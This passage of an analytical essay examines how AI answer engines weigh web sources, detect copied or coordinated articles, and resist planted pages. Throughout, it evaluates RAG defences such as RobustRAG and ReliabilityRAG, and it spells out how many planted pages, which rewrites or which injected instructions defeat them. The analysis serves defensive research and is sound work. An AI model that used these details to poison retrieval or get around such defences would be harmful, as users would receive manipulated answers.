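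The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so this doesn't show that the results were more accurate. Across all ten questions, the misleading documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) before the change and 14 (28%) after it. Their share rose on two questions.

Even this small benefit depended on accurate labels. Every misleading document carried a label marking it as user-generated or AI-generated. The researchers point out that someone who could label one as a journal article would avoid the penalty, and in an extra test, documents with false labels were harder to keep out. People who plant pages on the web don't label them, so the engine would first have to work out what kind of source it was reading.

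### Where scores for whole sites fail

A single score per site is least useful for open platforms, where anyone can post. Lin and colleagues left YouTube, Facebook, Medium and WordPress out of their analysis because they are not really news sites. A single score for Reddit would average comments from an experienced electrician, a joker and a paid promoter. It would be better to rate each account, which Hwang and colleagues' method allows, but most accounts have written too little on any one subject to have a track record. Without one, the weight of an anonymous comment should depend on who would have a reason to write it. A complaint about cancelling a broadband contract can deserve some weight, because few people gain by inventing one. An unprompted recommendation of a little-known supplement should get a ratio close to 1.

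Even a small share of paid articles can make a good site much less reliable as evidence. Suppose a newspaper's reporters would say a filter is certified with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.05 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose also that a fifth of the paper's articles on such products are paid placements, which would make the claim with probability 0.95 in either case. An engine that can't tell the two kinds of article apart has to average them, so the probability of seeing the claim is 0.91 if it is true and 0.23 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 4. Starting from even odds, the engine should be 80% confident after reading the article, compared with 95% if it knew a reporter had written it. Bylines, sponsorship labels and the section of the site can help distinguish paid articles from reporting, so an engine should keep that information when it extracts a passage.

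A lookalike domain copies the address of a trusted site with a small change, such as one extra letter. The model in Yao and colleagues' best-performing filter was given only the address, so a lookalike might fool it, though the researchers did not test this. An engine can avoid the problem by looking up the exact address in a stored list and treating any near match as unknown or suspicious. Some endings offer more protection, since only official bodies can register a .gov address. A stored rating should also lapse when a site changes hands, because a spammer may have bought the address for its reputation.

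A new site that is right has the opposite problem. Nobody has rated it, few pages link to it, and truth discovery has no earlier claims to judge it by. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a reliability of 0.35, lower than user-generated content. That would push down a local reporter's first story about contaminated water along with the spam. Having no information about a site is a reason to leave the odds roughly where they were and look for something in the article that the engine can check without trusting the author. If a new site's article on the filter gives a certificate number, the engine can look it up with the certifier, and a match would be strong evidence even if nobody had heard of the site.

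## When do agreeing pages count as corroboration?

Corroboration is the support a claim gets from further sources that did not simply copy the first. Nine articles call the water filter certified, but the certifier's register omits it. In the invented figures used earlier, each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the omission has a ratio of about 0.02. If the nine articles are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.5⁹, or about 38. Combined with the omission, that takes an engine from even odds to a 44% probability that the filter is certified. If eight of the writers copied the ninth, the engine should count the ratio of 1.5 only once, and the probability falls to 3%. If the manufacturer would have paid for all nine articles whether or not the filter had passed, they add nothing, and the omission alone gives a probability of 2%.

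The relation between the articles matters even more when the other evidence is weak. The last column of the table assumes a slower certifier, whose register omits 30% of certified filters.

| The nine articles | Combined ratio | Chance of certification | With the slower certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38 | 44% | 92% |
| Copies of one article | 1.5 | 3% | 31% |
| Published regardless of the truth | 1 | 2% | 23% |

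### Conditional independence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the articles are conditionally independent. For two sources X and Y, this means:

P(X and Y both make the claim, if true) = P(X makes it, if true) × P(Y makes it, if true)

The equation must also hold if the claim is false. In other words, once we know whether the filter is certified, learning what one writer said about it doesn't help us predict what the other said.

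Sources can meet this condition and still agree most of the time. Barnett (2019) points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree on at least two-thirds of yes-or-no questions. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of copying.

When the condition fails, an engine can still combine two sources with a more general formula:

ratio for X and Y = ratio for X × P(Y makes the claim, if it is true and X makes it) / P(Y makes the claim, if it is false and X makes it)

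The fraction after the multiplication sign measures the evidence Y adds. If a site reprints 80% of the press releases it receives and never checks them, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the reprint adds no evidence.

The figure of 38 also assumes that the engine hasn't missed reviews that don't mention the certification. It may have, because its queries contained the word "certified". In the same invented figures, a review that doesn't call the filter certified has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Three independent reviews of that kind would lower the combined ratio from 38 to 0.6, so the engine should also search for the filter's name alone.

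### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for trusting a majority in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which a group chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a larger group (with an odd number of members) is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 100% as it grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 73% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

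If eight members copy the ninth, the group is right only as often as that one person, 60% of the time. Members who never communicate can also make the same mistake if they have seen the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that secret voting stops people from copying votes but not from relying on the same dishonest witness.

The theorem can be restated for a single set of circumstances, such as all the cases with a dishonest witness. People's remaining mistakes may well be independent within that set, but most people may also be wrong, and then a larger group's majority is more likely to be wrong. The water-filter writers have this problem with uncertified filters. Each writer calls such a filter certified with probability 0.6, so each is right 40% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

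Complete agreement among nine independent writers would still be informative. All nine would say a filter was certified 39% of the time if it was, but only 1% of the time if it wasn't, which is where the ratio of 38 comes from. An engine that weighs evidence this way can learn from sources that would mislead a simple majority vote, if its estimates of their errors are sound.

### Can a follower add support?

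Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but once a listener knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees with the guru 80% or even 40% of the time, if the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Likewise, he argues that a rumour doesn't become more credible because a second and third person repeat it uncritically.

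Goldman holds that a second source adds support if it had some chance of avoiding the first one's mistake. Two eyewitnesses meet this test because one may see correctly what the other misperceives. A person can also meet it by hearing someone else's reasons, looking for objections and finding that the reasons hold up.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions which depend on others can sometimes have value as extra evidence. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the same mistake affects what philosophers say about rumours.

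In 2013, Jennifer Lackey developed a detailed objection to a general rule against dependent opinions. Barnett explains it with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad checks the answer first, his agreement is some evidence that it is right. If he doesn't check it but has satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his decision to copy her is evidence of her ability. Lackey accepts that Chad adds nothing if he merely parrots Beth, but she attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs, so she thinks the general rule is not needed.

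Barnett defends such a rule but defines dependence differently. One opinion depends completely on another if an observer who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. If Chad always copies Beth, his answer is predictable and adds no evidence. Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that Chad corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a right answer. If he agrees with her, the chance that they are right rises from 83% to 91%. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would raise it to 96%.

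Barnett's account also limits how much evidence a copier's choice of source provides. If we already know that Chad has judged Beth reliable, his copying her answer gives us no further reason to trust it. We would have just as much reason if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

Goldman's conclusion is right for copied web pages. A newspaper that subscribes to a news agency has presumably decided that the agency is reliable. That decision is a reason to trust the agency, but an engine should count it only once, not again for each reprint.

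Lackey's reply applies to an editor who verified the report. Suppose an editor receives the filter company's press release, asks to see the certificate, and then publishes the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The editor's article has a ratio of 9, more than five ordinary independent articles combined, even though the story came from the manufacturer. If the engine has already counted the press release and the register, this article raises the chance that the filter is certified from 3% to 21%. The engine needs evidence of the check, such as a certificate number it can look up, because someone who merely copied the story can also write that the claim was "verified".

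The engine often won't know whether the writers checked anything. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts' opinions as conditionally independent unless we have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field often share influences. His caution seems right for nine articles that make the same claim about an obscure product, since its manufacturer is the most likely source for all of them.

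Writers can also be dependent even if they have never been in contact. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time. If nobody misapplies the method, a million people who use it on one chicken will all agree, so their shared answer is only 90% likely to be right. This is true even if each of them discovered the method alone.

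Web publishers may increasingly share a method in this way. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked. If nine site owners asked the same language model about the filter and published its answer, they could all repeat the same mistake without reading one another's pages. Similarly, the researchers did not treat two related AI detectors as independent readings because the detectors' errors were too closely connected.

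### Copy detection

An engine usually has to infer copying from what the sites publish. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) showed in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful writers working independently will often give the same right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

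Their method compares the facts that two sites both state. It assumes that a site working alone makes a mistake with probability ε, that each fact has n possible wrong values, and that a copier copies a share c of its facts. The chance that two independent sites give the same wrong value is then ε²/n. If one site copies from the other, the chance is:

cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

The first part covers mistakes the site copied, and the second covers mistakes the two sites made independently. In a test on bookshops, the researchers set ε to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. The table shows what those settings imply.

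| The two sites give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right value | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different values | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

Suppose two articles about the water filter both give its weight, price, flow rate, height and cartridge life, and the engine initially assigns a 20% probability to copying. If the articles agree on all five facts and are correct, that probability rises to 38%. If they agree on all five but both give the cartridge life as 14 months when it is actually four, it rises above 99%. If both are correct on three facts but they differ on the other two, it falls below 2%.

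The ratio of 400 applies only to unusual mistakes. If there were only two plausible wrong values, a shared mistake would have a ratio of about 8. Many sites may independently give the same out-of-date value, so Dong and colleagues extend the method to allow for common mistakes.

An engine can use this test only if it has already identified the wrong answers, but it is looking for copies to help identify them. The researchers therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and which answers are true. Their example has five sources that state where five database researchers work. One source is right about everyone. Another is wrong about three people, and two more copy most of its answers, so a majority vote gets those three people wrong.

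In the first round, the algorithm flags the copiers, but it also estimates an 87% chance of copying between two independent sources that share only correct answers. It then reduces the votes of suspected copies, so the three votes for one wrong employer, the University of Washington, count as about 1.25, and Google, the right answer, wins. In the next round, the algorithm has better estimates of the truth, and its estimate for the two independent sources falls to 18%. The algorithm gets four of the five people right, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

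The bookshop test used 24,364 author lists from 877 online shops. The researchers checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copies instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Being copied was no sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

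Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate liars. They started with 25 ordinary sources, 20 of which copied from others, and added liars that all gave the same false answer to one question. Even 1,000 liars failed to get that answer accepted if they also copied one another on every other question. Six succeeded if they copied only half of their other answers and picked the rest at random. Four succeeded if one answered every other question correctly and the others copied 80% of its answers, but falsifying five answers at once this way took more than 700 liars. Planted pages that lie on only one question could succeed in a similar way, because they share very few mistakes.

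Copy detection also becomes less reliable when the copies outnumber everything else. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports that, in groups of AI agents, shared errors are a weaker sign of dependence when the dependent agents are the majority. The method can then treat the group's errors as truths. The paper's alternative relies on provenance or on how often the agents give the same answers, without first estimating which answers are true. An answer engine may need a similar approach in a data void, where planted pages can be the majority.

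### How one origin comes to look like many

News organisations routinely publish the same story under different names. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher because their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many copies were missing from it.

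The researchers classified 150 of the matched pairs, with an AI assistant drafting the labels. Fifty-two pairs carried the same news-agency story. Another 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated (one outlet licensed the other's material, or both licensed it from a third), and eight reproduced a press release. Most of the remaining pairs were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices. Readers may recognise a Reuters credit but are less likely to know that two local papers belong to the same company.

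Circular citation is harder to notice because the sources appear to support each other. Someone adds an unsupported claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without naming Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor cites the journalist's article as evidence for the claim. In 2008 an American student added a joke to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, claiming it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers and books repeated the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of the newspapers in support of it.

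A Wikipedia article may cite a newspaper that took the claim from Wikipedia itself. The current article wouldn't show this, but Wikipedia keeps old versions, so an answer engine could find the edit that added the claim and check whether any of the supporting sources is older. If none is, they may all trace back to that edit.

Coordinated articles can deliberately create the appearance of independent agreement, as the paid articles did in the network that Tang and colleagues traced in China. Copying leaves evidence in the text, but two publishers who agree on a lie and then write separate articles, with different wording and details, may leave none. Metales and colleagues call this collusion, and none of their methods solved it.

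A page can also mention a claim without supporting it. Germain suspected that his BBC article about the hot-dog hoax had strengthened the hoax in this way. An engine therefore needs to determine whether each page asserts the claim, doubts it or reports that someone else made it.

### Signs of a common origin

Comparing the wording of two pages is a good way to detect copying unless someone has rewritten one of them. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program caught 92% of copies that they had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, by removing the credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. They then had three language models rewrite 200 articles each while keeping the facts, and the program caught none of the 600 rewrites.

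The researchers had more success comparing the names, dates, numbers and quotations in two articles:

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

For example, if a later article contains 20 such items and 16 of them are in an earlier one, its novelty is 4/20, or 0.2. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When they told the model to add invented details, the share of rewrites caught fell to 74%.

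The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. It detected only 17% of articles based on a shared source, because journalists who rewrite an agency story or press release usually add new names and figures. A high novelty score therefore doesn't show that two reporters investigated separately.

An engine can combine several signs, and AI rewriting weakens some of them more than others.

| Sign | What the engine can check | Effect of an AI rewrite |
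|---|---|---|
| Wording | Long passages in common | Removes most of the evidence |
| Details | Few new names, numbers or quotations | Weakens the sign if the model invents details |
| Mistakes | The same unusual error | Leaves the error unless the model corrects it |
| Dates | Pages published within hours of each other | None, though publishers can change dates |
| Ownership | The same company, server or group of accounts | None, though owners can hide the connection |
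| Links and credits | The same press release, study or news agency | Can remove the credit or link |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Ten reporters may publish on the same day because they attended the same press conference, and ten honest articles may link to the same study. An unusual error shared by several pages is harder to explain innocently. It can also survive rewording, so a copy that changes every sentence about the water filter could still wrongly say that its cartridge lasts 14 months.

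Even one missed copy can matter, because it then looks like a second source. If a program catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten. In practice, the misses may cluster. Metales and colleagues made 20 groups of ten AI rewrites, and the novelty test missed at least one copy in three of the groups. If the misses had been independent, they would have expected this in about nine groups.

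Removing copies can still help a model that is easily swayed by repetition. In one test, researchers inserted false claims into real news articles and gave reports of the claims to phi4, a small open model. With ten AI-rewritten copies of an article, phi4 accepted 67% of the false claims. When the system showed it only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 14%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. When sources colluded, the same step lowered the share of false claims accepted only from 62% to 61%.

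### When agreement is genuine

An engine can also discount agreement too heavily. Metales and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an older model, claims about invented people. It accepted 64% of the false claims after reading one report and 76% after reading three identical copies. When a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story, it accepted none, although the three together should have counted for as much as one report. It also rejected all the true claims, so it was treating the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

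How much weight articles with a shared origin deserve depends on how reliable that origin is. Suppose the filter is in the certifier's register and each of the nine writers looked it up there. In the earlier figures, the register lists 98% of certified filters and 1% of uncertified ones, so a listing has a ratio of 98. An engine that treated the nine articles as one ordinary article would be 60% confident that the filter was certified, but if it knew the writers had read the register correctly, it should be 99% confident. Having nine writers helps protect against one of them misreading the entry but not against a mistake in the register, so their combined ratio can't exceed 98, however many writers look it up.

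Influencing one another can also make sources more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises a published proof that agreement is better evidence when experts are more independent. Experts who influence one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on truths, on falsehoods or on both. The proof assumes that it is all on falsehoods, and Wright points out that the opposite assumption would reverse the result.

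In his example, two experts with different knowledge discuss a problem and rule out alternatives that neither could rule out alone. A chemist and a lawyer might discover this way that the water filter is in the register under another brand name. Their agreement would then be worth more than if they had never spoken, because each supplied something the other lacked.

An engine that accepted only claims with two separate origins would also reject many true ones. Metales and colleagues simulated a news stream in which half of the true claims had a single origin, and such a rule rejected all of those. It still accepted 57% of the copied lies, because the copy detector sometimes missed a copy and counted it as a second origin. A local reporter's exclusive story about contaminated water would fail the rule until another reporter investigated, even if the first had published the laboratory results.

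## How well do technical defences against planted pages work?

Every technical defence relies on the assumption that whoever plants the pages can't do something, such as outnumber the honest pages or hide who published them. Most defences do well in tests where the assumption holds. It may not hold for real planters, especially in a data void or when a vendor sells posts in bulk.

### Answering from each page separately

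Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, so a single planted page can influence everything the model writes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question from each page separately, so a planted page can corrupt only the answer based on it, and the system then combines the answers.

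For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose a water filter isn't certified, and an engine retrieves ten pages that each state whether it is. If three of the pages are planted and say it is certified, the engine still gets the right answer by seven votes to three. If six are planted, the false answer wins by six to four, and the method has no way to correct the error.

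Three planted pages can also win if too few of the honest pages answer the question. For example, if only two of the seven mention certification and the model answers "I don't know" from the other five, the false answer wins by three to two. Under Xiang and colleagues' exact rule, the vote is safe only if the right answer's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. A lead of seven to nil is therefore safe against three planted pages, but a lead of five to two is not, because they can turn it into a tie.

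This rule can guarantee some answers. If the lead is large enough, the answer stays the same whatever the planted pages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With one planted page in ten, the small model Mistral 7B gave a correct and guaranteed answer to 71% of multiple-choice news questions, compared with 81% answered correctly when there was no attack.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages. Without an attack, Mistral answered 71% of 100 short-answer news questions correctly this way, compared with 69% using ordinary RAG. With a planted false passage, accuracy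 was 16% for ordinary RAG and 72% for RobustRAG. The guarantee covered only 38% of the questions, so a better-designed attack might do more damage than the one tested.

The keyword version's protection weakens quickly as planted pages are added. When all ten pages produce an answer, the default settings keep any keyword that appears in at least two of them. Two planted pages can therefore get an invented product's name into the final prompt, though one can't. The prompt lists the keywords alphabetically, without showing how many pages supported each one. A higher threshold would exclude the name, but it would also remove correct keywords that few pages mention. In the researchers' tests, the guarantee covered no questions once five of the ten pages were planted.

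Reducing pages to keywords also loses information. On a biography-writing task scored out of 100 by another language model, ordinary RAG averaged 78 and the keyword version averaged 65. A second version, which combines the model's predictions word by word, scored up to 71. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and version. It isn't designed for questions that require facts from several pages, because no single page supports the whole answer.

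### Searching for a consistent majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the language model answer from each page separately, but uses those answers only to choose pages. A second model compares every pair of answers and flags contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the language model writes its response from the full text of those pages. If two sets tie for largest, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked pages. For example, if pages 1, 2 and 3 are consistent and so are pages 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3.

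A computer can check every possible set for up to about 20 pages, or roughly a million sets. For 50 pages, the system instead draws 20 samples of two pages each, favouring high-ranked pages. It answers from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set of answers.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten pages. In the attacks, either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked page contained a prompt injection. The news columns show the percentage of questions the model got right, and the biography columns show a score out of 100 given by a language model.

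| Method | News, no attack | News, top page | News, bottom page | Biography, no attack | Biography, top page | Biography, bottom page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, even on biographies, where RobustRAG lost 20 points. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements, which are closer to the problem of weighing sources.

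Their mathematical guarantee holds if an attacker controls up to a fifth of the pages, or just under half if the contradiction checker never makes a mistake. With an imperfect checker, the chance of keeping a planted page is only guaranteed to shrink towards zero as the number of pages grows, which gives little assurance for ten pages. In a test with 50 pages, the sampling version still performed reasonably well with 20 planted pages, while RobustRAG deteriorated with far fewer. But the planted pages all had the lowest ranks, and the researchers had removed irrelevant pages.

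In the ten-page example, ReliabilityRAG keeps the seven honest pages when three are planted, and keeps the planted pages when there are six. If there are five of each, it keeps the group that includes the top-ranked page.

The method could do harm in the original water-filter case. If the engine treats the filter's absence from the register as a "no", the register contradicts all nine articles. The nine articles then form the largest consistent set, so the system removes the register before the model writes its response. Merging the articles into one source would leave a tie between that source and the register, which the merged source would probably win because it matches the question better and so ranks higher. Shen and colleagues also allow a reliability score to replace search rank, and a score that put the certifier first would settle the tie correctly.

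Shen and colleagues trust search rank because search companies have spent two decades making top positions hard to capture. That protection is weaker in a data void. It also doesn't stop someone from adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone could add text to several such pages at once to make retrieval more likely.

A planted page may not contradict the others. For example, a page that recommends the invented restaurant near Austin from the Cornell tests is compatible with pages that recommend other restaurants, unless the question asks for the single best one. A search for contradictions would probably leave that page in.

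### Debate and the model's own knowledge

Conflicting answers can both be right. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is correct for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show why an engine shouldn't always pick one answer.

RAMDocs is a set of 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents per question. About 3.8 of those documents support a right answer. The rest are irrelevant or contain misinformation, made by replacing a correct name or date in a real document. A response scores only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

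The MADAM-RAG method gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning. Each agent then reads the explanation and can defend or change its answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no answer changes.

AstuteRAG, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, also uses what the model learned in training. The model writes an extra document from that knowledge, sorts all the documents into groups whose members agree, and answers from the group it rates most reliable.

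The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.3 70B got right in three tests. FaithEval has contradictory documents and one right answer per question. AmbigDocs has several right answers per question and no added misinformation.

| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| AstuteRAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
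| MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |

Debate clearly helped on FaithEval. On RAMDocs, it got only nine more questions right out of 500 than putting all the documents in one prompt, even though it can take about 20 model calls per question. The gain was larger for a Qwen model, at 5.8 points, but no model answered more than 35% of RAMDocs questions correctly with any method.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing misinformation. They chose 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents that supported the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both AstuteRAG and the single prompt. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but remained higher than theirs.

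Debate may do worse against real planted pages than against these edited ones. A false date in an otherwise accurate document can clash with the details around it, whereas someone who writes a whole page can make all the details agree. The agents in MADAM-RAG can't look up who published a document, so they judge it by its text and the aggregator's explanation. A planted page could exploit this by describing an invented research method, which was enough to sway much stronger models in Pradhan and Goley's tests.

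The model's own knowledge is useful mainly when the retrieved documents are bad and the subject is familiar. On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini got 31% right with no documents and only 21% with all of them in one prompt. But AstuteRAG chooses one group of documents and so discards other right answers. On AmbigDocs, this cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 51.5% to 15%. AstuteRAG also did badly against prompt injection, which it was not designed to resist. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests with a small Llama model, an injected instruction in the top-ranked page reduced its accuracy from 66% to 3%. The model also can't write a reliable extra document about a product that came out after its training.

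Builders can also train a model to examine the pages before it answers. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to judge whether each document supports an answer, name the kind of conflict, and then answer or refuse. They scored refusals from 0 to 1, counting both needless refusals and failures to refuse as errors. The models scored at most 0.43 before this training and at least 0.83 after it. This is strong evidence that models can learn to notice when documents don't contain an answer. It is much weaker evidence about planted pages, because those usually do contain an answer and only 37 of the 736 test examples involved misinformation.

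### Detecting optimised text

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect from a page's text whether someone had optimised it for answer engines. The researchers started with 400 human-written pages from before October 2022, when few people could have been writing for answer engines. A language model polished a copy of each page and wrote a new article from a summary of its facts. All 1,200 texts counted as unoptimised. The researchers then produced 2,000 optimised texts from the human-written and AI-written versions, using eight methods, one of them carried out by people.

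Existing detectors often confused generative engine optimisation (GEO) with AI writing. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, had a good overall score, but its false-alarm rate was 77 percentage points higher on AI-written texts than on human-written ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each caught 99% of the texts from a method that makes blatant appeals to the model, but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of the texts that people had optimised.

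Chu and colleagues trained their own detector on pairs of texts to give an optimised version a higher GEO score than its original, and an AI-polished version about the same score as its original. This raised accuracy from 84% to 93%. The published results imply that the detector still wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written texts and 1% of human-written ones.

The researchers then ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real users' queries. It flagged 8.9% of them (9.1% of Gemini's pages and 8.1% of Google Search's). It flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages and 11 of the 54 Amazon pages.

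The true share of GEO pages could be lower. If AI wrote a quarter of the pages, close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web, and the detector made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would wrongly flag about 3.5% of ordinary pages. The true share would then be nearer 6%. The detector also flagged 16.4% of pages with a 2026 modification date, compared with 7.0% of those from 2024. Growth in AI writing could explain some of that rise, and only a fifth of the pages had a usable date.

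Even a perfect GEO detector wouldn't show which pages were false. A company whose water filter has passed its test has at least as much reason to optimise its page as a company whose filter has failed. A GEO flag is therefore weak evidence about whether the filter passed, with a likelihood ratio probably close to 1. Chu and colleagues make a similar point, and recommend using the detector for transparency and risk analysis, not for automatic blocking.

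A planted claim may also show no sign of optimisation. The 13-word recommendations in the Cornell tests read like ordinary comments, so a detector that judges whole pages would have little evidence to use.

Chu and colleagues also checked the links on flagged pages. They rated 69% of the citations as hard to verify, mostly because the cited sites had little editorial control. They did not check unflagged pages for comparison, so the figure doesn't show whether GEO pages are more poorly sourced than other pages. They also did not check whether the cited pages were accurate or supported the claims.

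### Account and platform signals

Tang and colleagues studied paid articles in China and concluded that defences based on text alone are not enough against coordinated posting, and that engines also need information about accounts and platforms. They measured the coordination but did not test a defence that uses it.

The signs of coordination were strong, but an engine can't detect them from a single article. One headline template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. After one Bilibili account posted about a client, another account in the network typically did so within 24 hours, compared with 90 hours if the timing had been random. For 68% of the main Bilibili accounts, the first article was a paid placement.

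To use these signals, an engine would need the full posting history of many accounts. Most of the engines in the study also reached the network's articles mainly through copies on other sites, where the original account may not be visible. Platforms have better information, including login records that outsiders never see. Yet Wenxin, which cited the network most, found it mainly on its own company's platform, so owning the platform isn't enough if the engine's builders don't use the platform's data.

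Account signals can also flag honest publishers. Tang and colleagues' rule matched 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles, and the researchers had to exclude them. An engine that blocked every matching account would lose those outlets' reporting, so it should discount only the articles that fit the pattern. A list of suspicious accounts also goes out of date quickly. More than half of the main Bilibili accounts that joined the network in 2025 had published no paid article in the last 60 days of the study.

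### When publishers adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack against it. Xiang and colleagues warn that this has happened many times in AI security. Their own guarantee covers attackers who know the defence, but only up to a fixed number of planted pages, so an attacker can respond by planting more. The vendor in the Fudan test charged $14 for 13 posts, though getting six of them into an engine's top ten would be harder than publishing them.

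ReliabilityRAG gives attackers another target, the model that checks for contradictions. That model was about 91% accurate on a standard test but only 70% on a deliberately difficult one. An attacker could try different wordings until the checker missed the contradiction. Giving more weight to reliable sites, or training a model to resist repetition, would make planting harder, but an attacker could still rent space on a reputable site. The filter for odd-sounding text in the Cornell tests was designed for garbled attacks and failed against fluent ones.

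Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, use game theory to study what happens when publishers keep editing their pages to win citations. They represent each page as a point in space, so that pages with similar meanings are close together. The engine's answer is another point, which it finds by averaging the pages closest to the question and sometimes adding its own knowledge. Pages closer to the answer get more of the credit. Each publisher tries to maximise:

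payoff = share of the credit − cost factor × distance from the original page

The second term is what publishers lose by moving away from what they wanted to say. If the cost factor is 0.5, an edit that moves a page by 0.2 loses the publisher 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the publisher's share of the credit by more than 0.1. Publishers take turns making any edit that improves their payoff. The system is stable if it reaches a point where no publisher can gain by editing.

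Whether publishers' competing edits settle down depends on how the engine divides credit among their pages. If the closest page gets all the credit, a tiny edit can raise a publisher's share from zero to one, and rivals keep overtaking each other. In simulations, this rule almost never led to stability, while sharing credit more gradually usually did. One gradual rule, in which credit falls steadily with distance, always leads to stability if the answer draws on every publisher's page. But answer engines normally use only a few pages, which removes that guarantee. One likely reason is that a small edit can move a page into or out of the retrieved group.

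*The Search for Stability* (2023), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, studied the same kind of competition in ranked search results, where a similar rule guaranteed stability. Ranked pages compete to be close to a fixed question, while pages in an answer engine compete to be close to an answer that changes whenever someone edits a page.

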